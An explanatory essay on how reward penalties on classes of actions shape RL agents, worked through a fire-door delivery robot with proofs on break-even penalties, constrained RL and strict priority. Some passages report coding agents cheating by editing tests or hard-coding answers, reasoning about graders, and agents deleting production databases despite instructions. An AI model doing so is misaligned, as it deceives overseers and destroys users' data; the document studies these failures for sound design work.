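# Penalising Classes of Actions in an Agent's Reward: Incentives, Lost Performance and Avoidance

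## What it means to penalise a class of actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which designers specify a task through numerical rewards. The AI system receives a reward after each action, and the designers set the rewards so that doing the task well earns more than doing it badly. Engineers have long used this method to train game-playing programs and robots, and they now use it to train language models that write code or carry out tasks on a computer. Sometimes the system does its task in a way that people object to. A common remedy is to subtract some reward each time it takes that kind of action. This penalty may stop the behaviour, but it may also make the system perform much worse, or the system may still cause the same harm by other means.

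### A delivery robot and a fire door

A robot that carries parcels around an office building is an *agent*, which means it makes choices. Its *state* is everything relevant about its situation at a given moment, such as where it is, whether it holds a parcel and which doors are shut. In each state it chooses an *action*, such as moving one step or opening a door, which leads to a new state and a reward. A *policy* specifies an action, or a probability for each action, for every state the robot could meet. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one whole run. When chance affects the run, designers use the expected return, which is the average over the ways the run could go. Many treatments also discount later rewards, but the robot example does not.

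An agent receives 100 for a delivery and loses 1 for each step. This is the *task reward*, the reward before any penalty. The shortest route goes through a fire door and takes 10 steps, for a return of 100 − 10 = 90. The *detour*, the best plan that never opens the door, takes 30 steps and returns 70. The task reward has no term for fire doors, so the best policy opens the door every time.

Now the designer subtracts an amount λ, the *penalty size*, whenever the robot opens a fire door. An action a in state s then earns

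r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · T(s, a)

where r is the task reward and T equals 1 if the action sets off the penalty and 0 if it does not. The door route now returns 90 − λ, while the detour stays at 70. With λ at 5 the door route still returns 85. With λ at 50 it returns 40.

The robot's choice depends only on the difference between the two routes' returns. If the designer subtracted 5 for every delivery, whichever route the robot took, both returns would fall by 5 and the robot would behave as before. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) uses both a uniform penalty and a selective one to train language models that must pool information. Every speaking turn carries a penalty of 0.05, but all the candidate responses being compared receive it, so it cancels out and discourages nothing. An invalid request, such as asking for data already in the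 agent's own briefing, carries a further penalty of 0.10. Only some responses receive this penalty, so it can change what the model learns to do.

### Harm, class and trigger

Suppose a building manager worries that if a robot opens a fire door, smoke and flames will spread through the doorway. The *harm* is the spread of the fire, not the opening of the door itself. The designer cannot easily write "do not help fires spread" into a reward, so the rule names a more concrete *penalised class*, "opening a fire door". Some equipment or code must then determine when to subtract the penalty λ. This is the *trigger*, and it could be a contact sensor on the frame that registers the door opening while the robot is within two metres. Only the trigger changes the reward, so the wording of the rule has no direct effect on the robot.

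Harm, an action in the penalised class and the trigger for the penalty do not always occur together. The robot may open the door on a quiet afternoon and shut it at once, incurring the penalty λ although no smoke would have passed. It may instead park under a door that a person has opened, so that the door cannot close. It then incurs no penalty because it has not opened the door, but the doorway is as dangerous as if it had. The sensor may also penalise the robot when a colleague walking in front of it opens the door. An agent that maximises its penalised return has a reason to avoid the trigger, but it has a reason to avoid the harm only to the extent that the trigger tracks it.

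The choice of trigger determines which actions are penalised. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents programming problems in a setting where they could easily cheat, either by editing the file of tests that checked their work or by writing a program that merely listed the expected answers. Both do the same harm, since the program appears to work but does not. The researchers looked for cheating with extra tests that they had held back from the agents, a language model acting as judge, and a detector for edits to the test files. They measured cheating and did not penalise it, but each method could serve as a trigger. An edit detector would miss a program that lists the expected answers, while held-back tests check the finished program and not any particular action. Gabor and colleagues found that the judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that the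 held-back tests added little.

A trigger can also depend on circumstances. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained agents with a rule engine, a program that takes an action and the state just before it and returns a verdict. Their motivating example is an agent that makes phone calls on a customer's behalf, for instance to settle a billing dispute. A call that is acceptable at eleven in the morning can be a violation at eleven at night. A class of actions is therefore, strictly, a class of state-action pairs. Because the only state the engine checks is the one before the action, it applies the same penalty whatever the action leads to.

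### What designers penalise, and why

Calls outside business hours are one of several classes that Li and Shi discuss. Another is destructive shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer such as "rm -rf", which deletes a directory and everything inside it without asking for confirmation. A third is from software repair, where an agent that cannot fix a bug may overwrite the test that exposes it. As with the fire door, a short program can recognise each of these actions when it happens. A later section describes Li and Shi's experiments with penalties of this sort.

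Penalties are appealing in large part because bad actions are easy to check for. Li and Shi argue that the environments in which agents work can detect bad moves easily and reliably but cannot certify progress. A program can detect that a command deletes a directory just by reading the command. But to judge whether an agent twenty minutes into a billing dispute is any nearer to a settlement, it would have to understand the dispute about as well as the agent does. Designers who reward progress anyway must rely on either a learned judge, which the agent may come to fool, or a rough proxy. In software repair, the natural proxy is the share of hidden tests that the program passes. Li and Shi found that with many capable models, every early attempt passed none of these tests, so the scores did not distinguish promising attempts from hopeless ones.

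The argument depends on how accurately the penalised action can be detected. A program can use a clock to check whether a call came after hours, but no short program can determine whether the caller was misleading. For classes like the second, the designer needs a *monitor*, a fallible classifier or model that judges during training whether the penalised action occurred.

The other reason for penalising actions is that the task reward alone often favours the bad move. The robot earns 90 by using the door and 70 by taking the other route. Phone agents often finish faster by breaking a rule, which raises their apparent success rate. Li and Shi nonetheless call such rules outcome-neutral, meaning that obeying or breaking them does not decide whether the agent completes the task. Both descriptions can hold, despite some tension between them, as the robot shows. It delivers the parcel by either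 route, and using the door only makes the delivery faster.

Coding agents supply the clearest recent evidence. Developers train and test them largely by whether their programs pass hidden tests, which gives the agents no reason to prefer an honest pass. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), frontier models facing hard problems tend to satisfy that reward by obtaining the answer instead of deriving it. The researchers came across the cheating while searching a large pool of candidate tasks for the hard ones, which they identified by measuring how much the reward varied over repeated attempts. Gabor and colleagues likewise observed explicit cheating by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

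Some penalties don't conflict with the task. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares two copies of a small language model trained on the same games, one with a penalty and one without. The penalised copy repeated itself less and won far more of the games that only one of the two could win. After 100 training steps, about 82% of its actions met their preconditions (what must be true for an action to work), against 68% for the other copy. Both copies shared a random seed, so this is a single comparison, but the direction makes sense because repetition was no use to the agent in the first place. Penalties on useful actions, such as the robot opening the fire door, are the harder case.

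### Penalties compared with other restraints

A designer could penalise the outcome instead of the action, for example by subtracting reward only if smoke spreads. This targets the harm more directly, but fires are rare, so the robot could open the door thousands of times before it was ever penalised. Even then, the penalty would give little indication of which of the robot's many actions had been at fault. *ProAS* (2026) documents the same difficulty in language-model agents whose training depends on whether a whole attempt succeeds. When an attempt fails, training makes every action in it less likely, including the good ones. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, 93.1% of the actions that made no progress occurred in failed attempts. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figure was 76.1%. Many of the late ones were hardly mistakes in themselves, because earlier errors had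 already put the agent in a hopeless position. Penalising a specific action avoids this problem, provided that the designer knows in advance which action to penalise.

Withholding reward also differs from a penalty, because it has no effect when there is no reward to withhold. Suppose the designer gives no reward for a parcel that comes through the fire door. The door route then returns −10 instead of 90, as if λ were 100. But if the robot opens the door and then loses the parcel, withholding takes nothing from its return, while a penalty would still subtract λ. Some rewards that designers describe as penalties behave like withheld reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a scheme for training a model on a mathematics problem in which the model loses 0.3 for reasoning in circles without reaching the answer and 0.5 for leaving the answer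 out of the required format. The scheme then raises any negative total to zero. Going in circles would therefore reduce an attempt with 0.6 in partial credit to 0.3, but would not lower the total for an attempt with no credit.

The designer could instead lock the door. Removing an action from the agent's options in this way is known as *masking*. A penalty leaves the action available but reduces the reward for taking it, so with λ at 50, the robot would still go through the door if the detour took more than 60 steps.

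Telling an agent not to do something neither penalises the action nor prevents it. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reported that a coding agent deleted a company's production database although its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Fortune (2025) had reported a similar case the year before, in which an agent from the company Replit wiped a live database during a freeze on all changes. Railway, the cloud provider in the 2026 case, later confirmed to Live Science that it had restored the data (*'I violated every principle I was given'*). Because the data was restored, a penalty on the outcome, lost data, might have been very small if assessed a few days later, whereas a penalty on the action, running a destructive command, would have applied in full at the moment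 of deletion.

### Agents that plan and networks with habits

So far, the robot has been a planner. It uses a map, the rewards and the penalty to calculate the return of each route, then takes the route with the highest return. If the designer raises λ, the robot may take a different route on its next run.

Most penalties in current AI systems are instead used to train a neural network. Each penalty adjusts the network to make it less likely to take the same action in similar situations. After training, the network usually receives no reward and acts on the tendencies it learned, so raising λ then has no effect. A planner can take a penalty into account without ever having incurred it, but a network that never tried the fire door during training learned nothing from the penalty. The network may also learn to avoid the wrong set of actions. For example, a robot trained in a building with red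 fire doors might avoid every red door but still open a grey fire door.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, made the general form of this argument. He proposed testing whether a trained agent pursues reward by seeing which it reliably chooses, reward without the completed task or the completed task without reward. He expected that most agents would not choose the reward. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computation led up to it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin has mostly been processing rubbish and bins, so it comes to seek tidy rooms and not the reward signal. He limited the claim to policy-gradient methods, a common family of training methods, and granted that some algorithms provably arrive at the policy with the highest return. Value iteration, for instance, estimates the value of every state and passes the value of distant rewards back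 from state to state until the estimates settle. He argued that such guarantees rest on conditions that fail in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) starts from the opposite picture, describing training as a form of search through possible policies for the one that expects the most reward. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a search can select for high reward without producing an agent that wants it. Still, according to a forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The distinction is even less clear for language models, which can already reason about rewards and tests when this kind of training begins. Schoen and Nitishinskaya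 of OpenAI (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found that explicit reasoning about reward and grading increased over part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model.

A trained network is likely to behave much like the planner in situations it practised often with the penalty in force, but there is much less reason to expect this elsewhere. The planner is still the right place to begin, because its response to any penalty depends only on the returns.

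## How the size of the penalty changes the agent's best plan

Two numbers for each plan determine how a planner responds to a penalty. J is the expected task return, the average amount that the plan earns before any penalty. N is the expected number of penalised actions in a run, so a plan that opens the fire door on one run in five has an N of 0.2. Each penalised action costs λ, and the planner therefore chooses the plan with the largest value of

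J − λN

Strictly, N counts the times the trigger fires. This equals the number of violations as long as the door sensor makes no mistakes, which is a useful assumption for working out what λ does. If the designer discounts later rewards, N discounts later violations in the same way, and the rest of the argument still holds.

### The break-even penalty

The robot's door route has J = 90 and N = 1, and the detour has J = 70 and N = 0. The door route wins as long as 90 − λ is more than 70, so the *break-even penalty*, at which the robot is indifferent between the two, is 20. For any plan A that earns more than plan B but takes more penalised actions,

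break-even λ = (J of A − J of B) / (N of A − N of B)

The break-even penalty is the extra task reward that A earns per extra penalised action. It differs from the *instrumental value* of the class, which is the total task reward lost by taking the detour. If the short route went through two fire doors and still earned 90, the instrumental value would be 20 but the break-even penalty would be only 10, because the robot would incur λ twice.

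When the robot has only two routes, its best plan switches at a single penalty, λ = 20. Any penalty below 20 lowers the robot's return without changing its behaviour, so a designer who tried 5 and then 10 might conclude that penalties do not work. Above 20 the robot takes the detour, and raising λ from 21 to 2,000 has no further effect on its behaviour. A task with many plans and situations has many break-even points, so behaviour appears to change more gradually as λ rises.

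Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, observed such a curve in the arcade game Pac-Man. They penalised their agents for eating ghosts, which are worth 200 points each, and tried penalties between 50 and 5,000 per ghost. As the penalty rose, the agents ate fewer ghosts and scored less, until both levelled off. Without a penalty, the agents ate about 3.7 ghosts per game and scored about 1,490. With a penalty of 1,637, the value selected by the researchers' search, they ate fewer than 0.01 per game and scored between 839 and 869, depending on the learning algorithm. Their scores fell by less than the roughly 740 points the uneaten ghosts were worth, because they made up a little of the loss elsewhere, in part by winning more games.

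### Why a larger penalty never leads to more violations

Raising λ can never make a planner take more penalised actions, and it can never make it earn more task reward. The proof uses only the fact that the planner picks the best plan at each penalty size. Take a penalty size λ₁ and a larger one λ₂. Let the planner's choice at λ₁ have the values J₁ and N₁, and its choice at λ₂ the values J₂ and N₂. Each choice is at least as good as the other at its own penalty size:

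J₁ − λ₁N₁ ≥ J₂ − λ₁N₂

J₂ − λ₂N₂ ≥ J₁ − λ₂N₁

Add the two lines. J₁ and J₂ appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

(λ₂ − λ₁)(N₁ − N₂) ≥ 0

Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, N₁ must be at least as large as N₂. The top inequality also rearranges to J₁ − J₂ ≥ λ₁(N₁ − N₂). The right-hand side cannot be negative, so J₁ is at least as large as J₂.

The proof holds for any building and any task, however the planner breaks ties. But it assumes that the agent finds the best plan, and a learning agent may not. Neufeld and colleagues also gave their agents two conflicting rules, one that forbade eating ghosts and one that required eating a ghost early in the game. With the same penalties, agents trained with one algorithm won 82% of their games and agents trained with another won 18%, so at least one group had not learned the best plan.

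### Charges that leave the best plan unchanged

If the door sensor misfires once whenever the robot starts up, the break-even penalty is still 20. The misfire adds the same penalty to every plan, so it doesn't change which plan is best.

This is only true if every plan incurs the same number of charges. If a faulty sensor fired at every step, the door route would incur 10 charges and the detour 30. The penalty would then favour the door route, which is the opposite of what the designer wanted. With λ above 9, even the door route would have a negative return, and the robot would do best to refuse the job.

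Designers sometimes want a reward that has no effect on the best plan. In *reward shaping*, they add extra rewards during training to guide a learner towards good behaviour sooner, and they do not want the extra rewards to become the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a form of shaping that is safe in this respect. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Each move from s to a new state s′ then earns an additional

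γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, equal to 1 if there is no discounting. For the robot, the potential could be minus the distance to the delivery point, so that (without discounting) it gains a little with each step closer and loses it again with each step away.

Over a whole run these additions cancel almost completely, because the robot loses on leaving a state the potential it gained on entering it. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that after T steps the return has changed only by γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state and s_T the last one. Φ(s₀) does not depend on the policy. γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero in an endless discounted run if the potentials are bounded, and in a run that ends, the designer can set the potential of every final state to zero. Every plan's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the robot cannot profit by going round in circles. *A Unified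 Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single moves around a loop may each earn a positive shaping reward, but the discounted sum is still the same for every policy.

A fire-door penalty cannot be potential-based. The door route and the detour start in the same bay and end at the same desk, so without discounting any potential would add the same total to both, but the penalty applies only to the door route. To make the penalty potential-based, the designer would have to add λ back once the robot was through the door, and the robot would go back to using the door. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best. A penalty on a class of actions works only because it can change the best policy, which potential-based shaping cannot do.

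### The penalty as a price

Sometimes the designer can estimate how much harm a penalised action does. Suppose that each opening of the fire door does 35 units of harm on average, on the scale where a delivery is worth 100. The building manager then wants the robot to maximise J − 35N, which it does if λ is 35. On an ordinary day the robot takes the detour, because using the door would raise J by 20 but add a penalty of 35. If builders block the usual corridor and the detour grows to 60 steps, using the door raises J by 50, so the robot opens it. The manager should be content, since avoiding the door would have lowered J by 50 to prevent an average of 35 units of harm.

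With λ at 5, the robot takes the penalty on every run and keeps a return of 85. The true value of the run, after the harm, is 90 − 35 = 55, while the detour would have been worth 70. With λ at 200, the robot is too careful. On the day of the building work it walks the 60 steps, giving up 50 units to prevent 35 units of harm. But λ need not match the true harm exactly, because an error matters only when a break-even point lies between the two. On an ordinary day, any value above 20 leads to the same choice as 35.

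A single λ also matches the harm only if the harm is the same each time. Opening the door during a fire is far worse than opening it on a quiet afternoon, so a λ equal to the average harm is much too low in the first case and too high in the second. A designer who can detect the difference can let λ depend on the state.

Many rules are meant to forbid an action, not to set a price on it. The title of Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) refers to the legal version of this distinction. *Prices and Sanctions?*, a teaching page from Living Economics, describes a price as the cost of doing something permitted and a sanction as a punishment for doing something forbidden. Many people treat a parking fine as the price of a convenient space, but few would say the same of a fine for drunk driving. The expression J − λN doesn't include this distinction, so the planner opens the door whenever doing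 so is worth more than λ, whatever the designer intended.

People can respond quite differently from a planner. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) introduced a fine for parents who collected their children late from a group of day-care centres. The number of late parents rose significantly and did not fall after the fine ended. The proof above rules out such an increase for a planner, but it assumes that raising λ leaves every plan's J and N unchanged. According to Gneezy and Rustichini, fines can change the information people have. For example, a parent might infer from a small fine that the staff do not mind lateness very much.

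### A plan that no fixed penalty selects

Now suppose that the robot's building has two fire doors and that the robot has three plans. The two-door plan earns 90, the one-door plan earns 75 and the no-door plan earns 70. The designer considers one opening per run acceptable and would like the robot to use the one-door plan. These are the returns after the penalty:

| Penalty size λ | Two-door plan (90, 2) | One-door plan (75, 1) | No-door plan (70, 0) |
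|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 75 | 70 |
| 5 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| 10 | 70 | 65 | 70 |
| 15 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| 20 | 50 | 55 | 70 |

The one-door plan is never the best, because it beats the two-door plan only if λ is more than 15 and beats the no-door plan only if λ is less than 5. The robot switches from opening two doors to opening none at λ = 10.

No penalty makes the one-door plan best, because the first opening is worth only 5 to the robot and the second is worth 15. Perhaps the first door only leads into a stairwell, and the second leads from there to the delivery point. Any penalty low enough to make the first opening worthwhile makes the second even more so. If the first opening were worth 15 and the second 5, any λ between 5 and 15 would make the one-door plan best.

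A graph of J against N shows the same fact. The straight line from the no-door plan to the two-door plan passes through J = 80 at N = 1, above the one-door plan at J = 75. Under a fixed penalty, a plan can be best only if no line between two other plans passes above it.

This limitation has been familiar in operations research, the mathematics of allocating resources, since the 1960s. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, described charging for each limited resource as a "fail-safe" method, meaning that it may not find a solution, but any solution it finds is a true one. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, restated the result behind this. For the robot, it means that the plan that is best at a given λ earns the most task reward of all the plans with no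 more penalised actions than it has. A rival with a lower or equal N incurs no more penalty, so if it also earned more task reward, its total would be higher and the agent would have chosen it instead. But Brooks and Geoffrion noted that for many practical problems, no set of charges leads to the exact limit the planner wants.

The designer can also obtain the one-door plan by making the penalty grow, from 0 for the first opening to 20 for the second. The two-door plan then returns 70, the one-door plan 75 and the no-door plan 70. Alternatively, the designer can cap openings at one per run, which excludes the two-door plan and leaves the one-door plan as the best remaining. Both methods depend on whether the robot has already opened a door, so the designer must include this in its state.

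If the cap instead applies to the average number of openings, the robot can toss a coin before each run and use the two-door plan on heads and the no-door plan on tails. On average, it opens one door per run and earns (90 + 70) / 2 = 80, more than it would earn with the one-door plan. Brooks and Geoffrion showed that linear programming, a standard method for problems with only straight-line relationships, can find such mixtures by treating the share of each plan as a probability. A single cap never requires a mixture of more than two plans.

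The right cap depends on the harm. If each opening wears out a door seal, only the total matters and the mixture is better. If two open doors in one run would let smoke pass right through the building, the mixture creates that danger in half of all runs, so the designer needs the cap on each run.

### Penalties that adjust during training

Once the designer states a limit, the robot has a *constrained decision problem*: maximise J among the policies for which N is at most some cap c. Researchers usually solve such problems by means of a penalty after all, but they let the training procedure adjust its size. Mathematicians call a penalty size used in this way a *Lagrange multiplier*. The training procedure looks for the policy that maximises

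J − λ(N − c)

Since λc is the same for every policy, this is the original penalised problem. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) explains that the designer can therefore use ordinary reinforcement learning methods for this step. After each round of training, the procedure changes the penalty:

new λ = λ + η(N − c), or zero if that is negative

where η is a step size. If the agent exceeds the cap, the penalty rises. If it stays below the cap, the penalty falls.

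Suppose the building has two doors, the cap is one opening on average, and η = 3. λ starts at zero and the robot opens both doors. This is one over the cap, so λ rises in steps of 3 until it reaches 12, where the no-door plan is best. The robot is now one under the cap, so λ falls to 9, the robot returns to the two-door plan, and λ rises to 12 again. This cycle repeats for as long as the procedure runs. On average the robot opens one door per run and earns 80, which is the best that an average cap allows. But if the designer stops training, the robot will either always open both doors or never open any.

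In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) found this problem in a task with only three locations. An agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two outposts and otherwise as much time as possible at a base. From the base it must go to one of the outposts, and from an outpost it can stay or return to the base. Tossing a fair coin at every choice solves the task, but no fixed weights on the three locations teach the agent to do this. If the base earns more than either outpost, the agent spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the outposts. If one outpost earns the most, the agent stays there forever. If all three earn the same, every policy is equally good, so the agent has no reason to learn the right one.

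The cycling is surprising because penalties can be used to calculate exactly how much the best policy within the cap earns. For any λ, no policy that keeps to the average cap can earn more than the highest value of J − λ(N − c). In the building with two doors, this limit is lowest at λ = 10, where it is 70 + 10 = 80, exactly what the coin-tossing robot earns. A problem in which the lowest limit equals the best policy's return has no *duality gap*, and this is true of constrained reinforcement learning in general when the caps apply to averages. But as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain, this result gives the value of the best policy without identifying the policy. At λ = 10 the two-door plan, the no-door plan and every mixture of them have the same penalised return, but only some of the mixtures keep to the cap.

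They solve this by giving the agent the current multipliers as part of its state and continuing to adjust them after training. The agent learns what to do at each penalty size, and in use it switches between behaviours as the penalties rise and fall. Each multiplier records how far the agent has fallen behind on a requirement. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, the agent meets every requirement in the long run and comes close to the best possible task reward. In a larger test, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. The guarantee covers long-run averages, so it would not prevent a robot from opening two doors on a particular afternoon.

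*A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (2024) shows that if no policy can meet the cap, the penalty grows towards infinity. Suppose a robot cannot refuse a job and cannot leave its bay without opening a fire door. Under a cap of zero door openings, the penalty would keep growing and the robot would go on opening the door.

### Constraints or fixed penalties

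Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, argue that designers should state non-negotiable requirements as constraints. They write about neural network training in general, where a requirement might concern safety, fairness or model size. Part of their argument uses a continuous version of the one-door plan problem. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 so that cos x is as small as possible while sin x stays at or below a limit ε, which lies between 0 and 1. The best choice is the point where sin x equals ε. But if the designer minimises cos x + c·sin x instead, the solution is always at one end of the range. It is π/2 when c is below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 when c is above 1, which meets the limit but makes cos x larger than necessary.

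They also argue that finding the right coefficient takes work. The designer can't tell from the size of a penalty how many violations to expect, so the designer has to train a model, look at the result and try again. In one example, they needed seven complete training runs to get a network to use at most half of its connections and come within one percentage point of that target. In another, a classifier had to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients from 0 to 100, and none came within a percentage point of the target. A coefficient of 1 gave 54%, and the next one, 2.15, gave 75%, with an accuracy of only 74%. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for an adjustable penalty, 15 reached the target, with an accuracy of 84%.

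That comparison is weaker evidence against fixed penalties than it looks. The adjustable penalty settled at about 1.83, in the gap between 1 and 2.15, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a fixed coefficient that worked. The experiment does show that the adjustable method is much less sensitive to a careless choice. The method also added only about 5% to the training time in this example and under 2% in the network example.

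Their last argument is about accountability. An inspector can check the claim "at most one fire-door opening in a thousand runs", and anyone who relaxes it has to change the number openly. Lowering λ from 50 to 30 may relax the rule just as much, but it looks like routine tuning. This seems to be the strongest of the three arguments, because it would apply even if the right coefficient were easy to find.

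Fixed penalties also have advantages. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is often the better choice when the designer merely wants to discourage something, and that fixed penalties are simple and often work well enough. Constrained training can oscillate, as the robot's did. In the cosine example, the basic adjustable penalty converged to the right answer only after the researchers damped its movements, which adds another setting to tune. A network that meets a constraint on its training data may also break it on new data, although penalties have the same weakness.

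A penalty is also better than a cap when the designer knows how much harm each violation does. If each opening does 35 units of harm, the designer should set the penalty at 35 and let the number of openings vary with the circumstances. A cap would make the robot avoid valuable openings in a month of building work and allow pointless ones in a quiet month. A cap makes more sense when the designer knows how many violations are acceptable but cannot quantify the harm of each.

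### Very large penalties and strict priority

Any penalty above 20 keeps the robot away from the door. A much larger one, such as a million or infinity, does no harm if some useful plan has no chance of a violation, but in a real building such a plan may not exist. Suppose that on one detour in 10,000, somebody bumps into the robot and pushes it through the fire door. The detour then has an N of 0.0001, and only staying in the charging bay, which earns nothing, has an N of zero. The detour returns 70 − 0.0001λ, so the robot never leaves its bay if λ is above 700,000.

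With an infinite penalty, every plan that has any chance of a violation has an expected return of minus infinity. If even the bay carries a tiny risk, the robot has no basis for choosing between plans. Designers can avoid this by using strict priority, also called a *lexicographic* ordering, in which the agent first minimises N and considers J only to break ties. But exact ties are rare when every plan carries some small risk. A robot with strict priority would give up any number of deliveries to reduce the chance of a violation by one in a billion, and anyone who could persuade it that such a reduction was available could make it do almost anything. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that stays in the garage because its first priority is to avoid collisions and every journey carries some risk.

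If there are finitely many plans, a large enough finite λ always produces the same choice as strict priority. Any λ greater than the range of J divided by the smallest nonzero difference in N between two plans is enough. For the robot, this bound is 90 / 0.0001, or 900,000. Simple environments can hide the danger, because a fully compliant plan may still do the task in them. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) trained a Pac-Man agent not to eat ghosts, using a weighted sum and a version of strict priority, and both methods led to the same policy. Neufeld reports that the approach works whatever the size of the punishment. That is expected under strict priority, because multiplying every punishment by ten does not change which plan has the least punishment. In a weighted sum, however, the punishment multiplied by its weight still has to exceed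 the break-even point.

A probability threshold is one way to keep the task relevant to the robot's choice of plan. The designer allows any plan with less than, say, a 1% chance of a violation, and the robot picks the allowed plan that earns the most. The robot then takes the detour, which has a risk of one in 10,000. But the threshold treats all risks below 1% alike, so the robot would accept a risk of 0.9% instead of one in a million to save a single step. The risks also add up over repeated runs. If each run carries a 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in 100 runs is about 63%. The threshold therefore has to cover the whole period the designer cares about, not each action or run separately.

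Another is to keep the penalty finite. With λ at 1,000, the risk of being pushed through the door lowers the return of the detour by only 0.1, while opening the door on purpose still lowers the return by 1,000. Any value from just above 20 up to 700,000 makes the robot deliver its parcels by the detour, so here the designer hardly needs to know how large the harm is. The range shrinks as the unavoidable risk grows. If people pushed the robot through the door on one detour in ten, the upper end of the range would be 700. A designer might also limit the total penalty for a run, but once the robot had reached that limit, further violations would carry no penalty.

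Neufeld and colleagues relax the strict priority ordering. They train agents under many sets of penalties and score each set by adding the agent's average game result, as a share of the maximum, to a weighted measure of how well it kept each rule. Each rule's weight is a power of a number b, which they set to 10, and more important rules get higher powers. A very large b reproduces strict priority, and a b close to 1 gives all the rules and the game nearly equal weight.

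One experiment tested the effect of b with two rules. The more important rule required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, and the other forbade it to eat ghosts of one colour. As b increased, the agents followed the more important rule slightly better and the other much worse. A designer who chooses a smaller b therefore gives up a little compliance with the more important rule for a large gain in compliance with the other.

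The search took a lot of computing time, with 100 trials for each set of rules, five agents per trial, and about five hours for each of the longest training runs. Each agent also maximised a fixed weighted sum, so in the building with two fire doors the same search would not find the one-door plan at any value of b.

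## Why performance falls when the penalised actions are useful

A larger penalty never raises a planner's task reward, as the previous section proved. The amount it loses depends on how useful the penalised actions were and on what the planner can do instead.

### Limits on the loss

Let A be the plan the agent follows when there is no penalty, and let B be the plan it follows when each penalised action costs λ. With the penalty in force, B must be at least as good as A:

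J_B − λN_B ≥ J_A − λN_A

Rearranging this gives an upper limit on the lost task reward:

J_A − J_B ≤ λ(N_A − N_B)

The agent gives up at most λ for each penalised action it stops taking. If an action were worth more than that, the agent would do better to take it and accept the penalty.

The detour D sets another limit. It contains no penalised actions, so its return is J_D whatever the penalty. B must be at least as good as D, which means that J_B − λN_B ≥ J_D. Since λN_B cannot be negative, J_B is at least J_D, and

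J_A − J_B ≤ J_A − J_D

The right-hand side is the instrumental value of the class. For the robot it is 90 − 70 = 20, so the robot never loses more than 20, even if λ is 1,000.

The limit based on λ is useful when the designer does not know what the detour would earn. The designer can count N_A by watching the agent before adding the penalty, and a planner's loss cannot exceed λN_A. For example, an agent that deletes three files per job and is penalised 0.01 for each can lose at most 0.03 in task reward per job. The limit is loose when the penalty is large. In Neufeld and colleagues' Pac-Man experiment, it is about 6,000 points per game, more than nine times what the agents lost.

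The instrumental value can be anything from zero to the whole value of the task. If builders open a new corridor that also takes 10 steps, the robot can earn 90 without using the fire door, so any penalty above zero keeps it away from the door with no loss of performance. But if the fire door is the only way to the delivery point, the best plan without a violation is to stay in the charging bay and earn nothing. The robot still delivers when λ is 89, but when λ is 91 it stays in the bay, and the loss rises from 0 to 90. This is the *inaction trap*, in which an agent avoids penalties by doing nothing useful.

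Most agents have some jobs that need the penalised action and some that do not. Suppose that half of the robot's deliveries have an equally short route that avoids the door, the other half require the door, and the robot has been using the door for all of them. A penalty of 50 stops only the unnecessary openings, so door openings fall by half and task reward does not fall. A penalty of 100 also stops the necessary openings, so the robot makes only half of its deliveries. As λ rises, a planner gives up the least useful actions first.

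### What makes the loss large

A class that is too broad covers harmless and necessary actions as well as harmful ones. Suppose the designer cannot easily tell fire doors from other doors and penalises the robot for opening any door. The detour goes through two ordinary doors, so it now returns 70 − 2λ, while the fire-door route returns 90 − λ. The robot still takes the fire-door route at every penalty up to 90, and above 90 it stays in its bay and leaves the task undone. Penalising only fire doors would have kept the fire door shut and reduced the return by 20.

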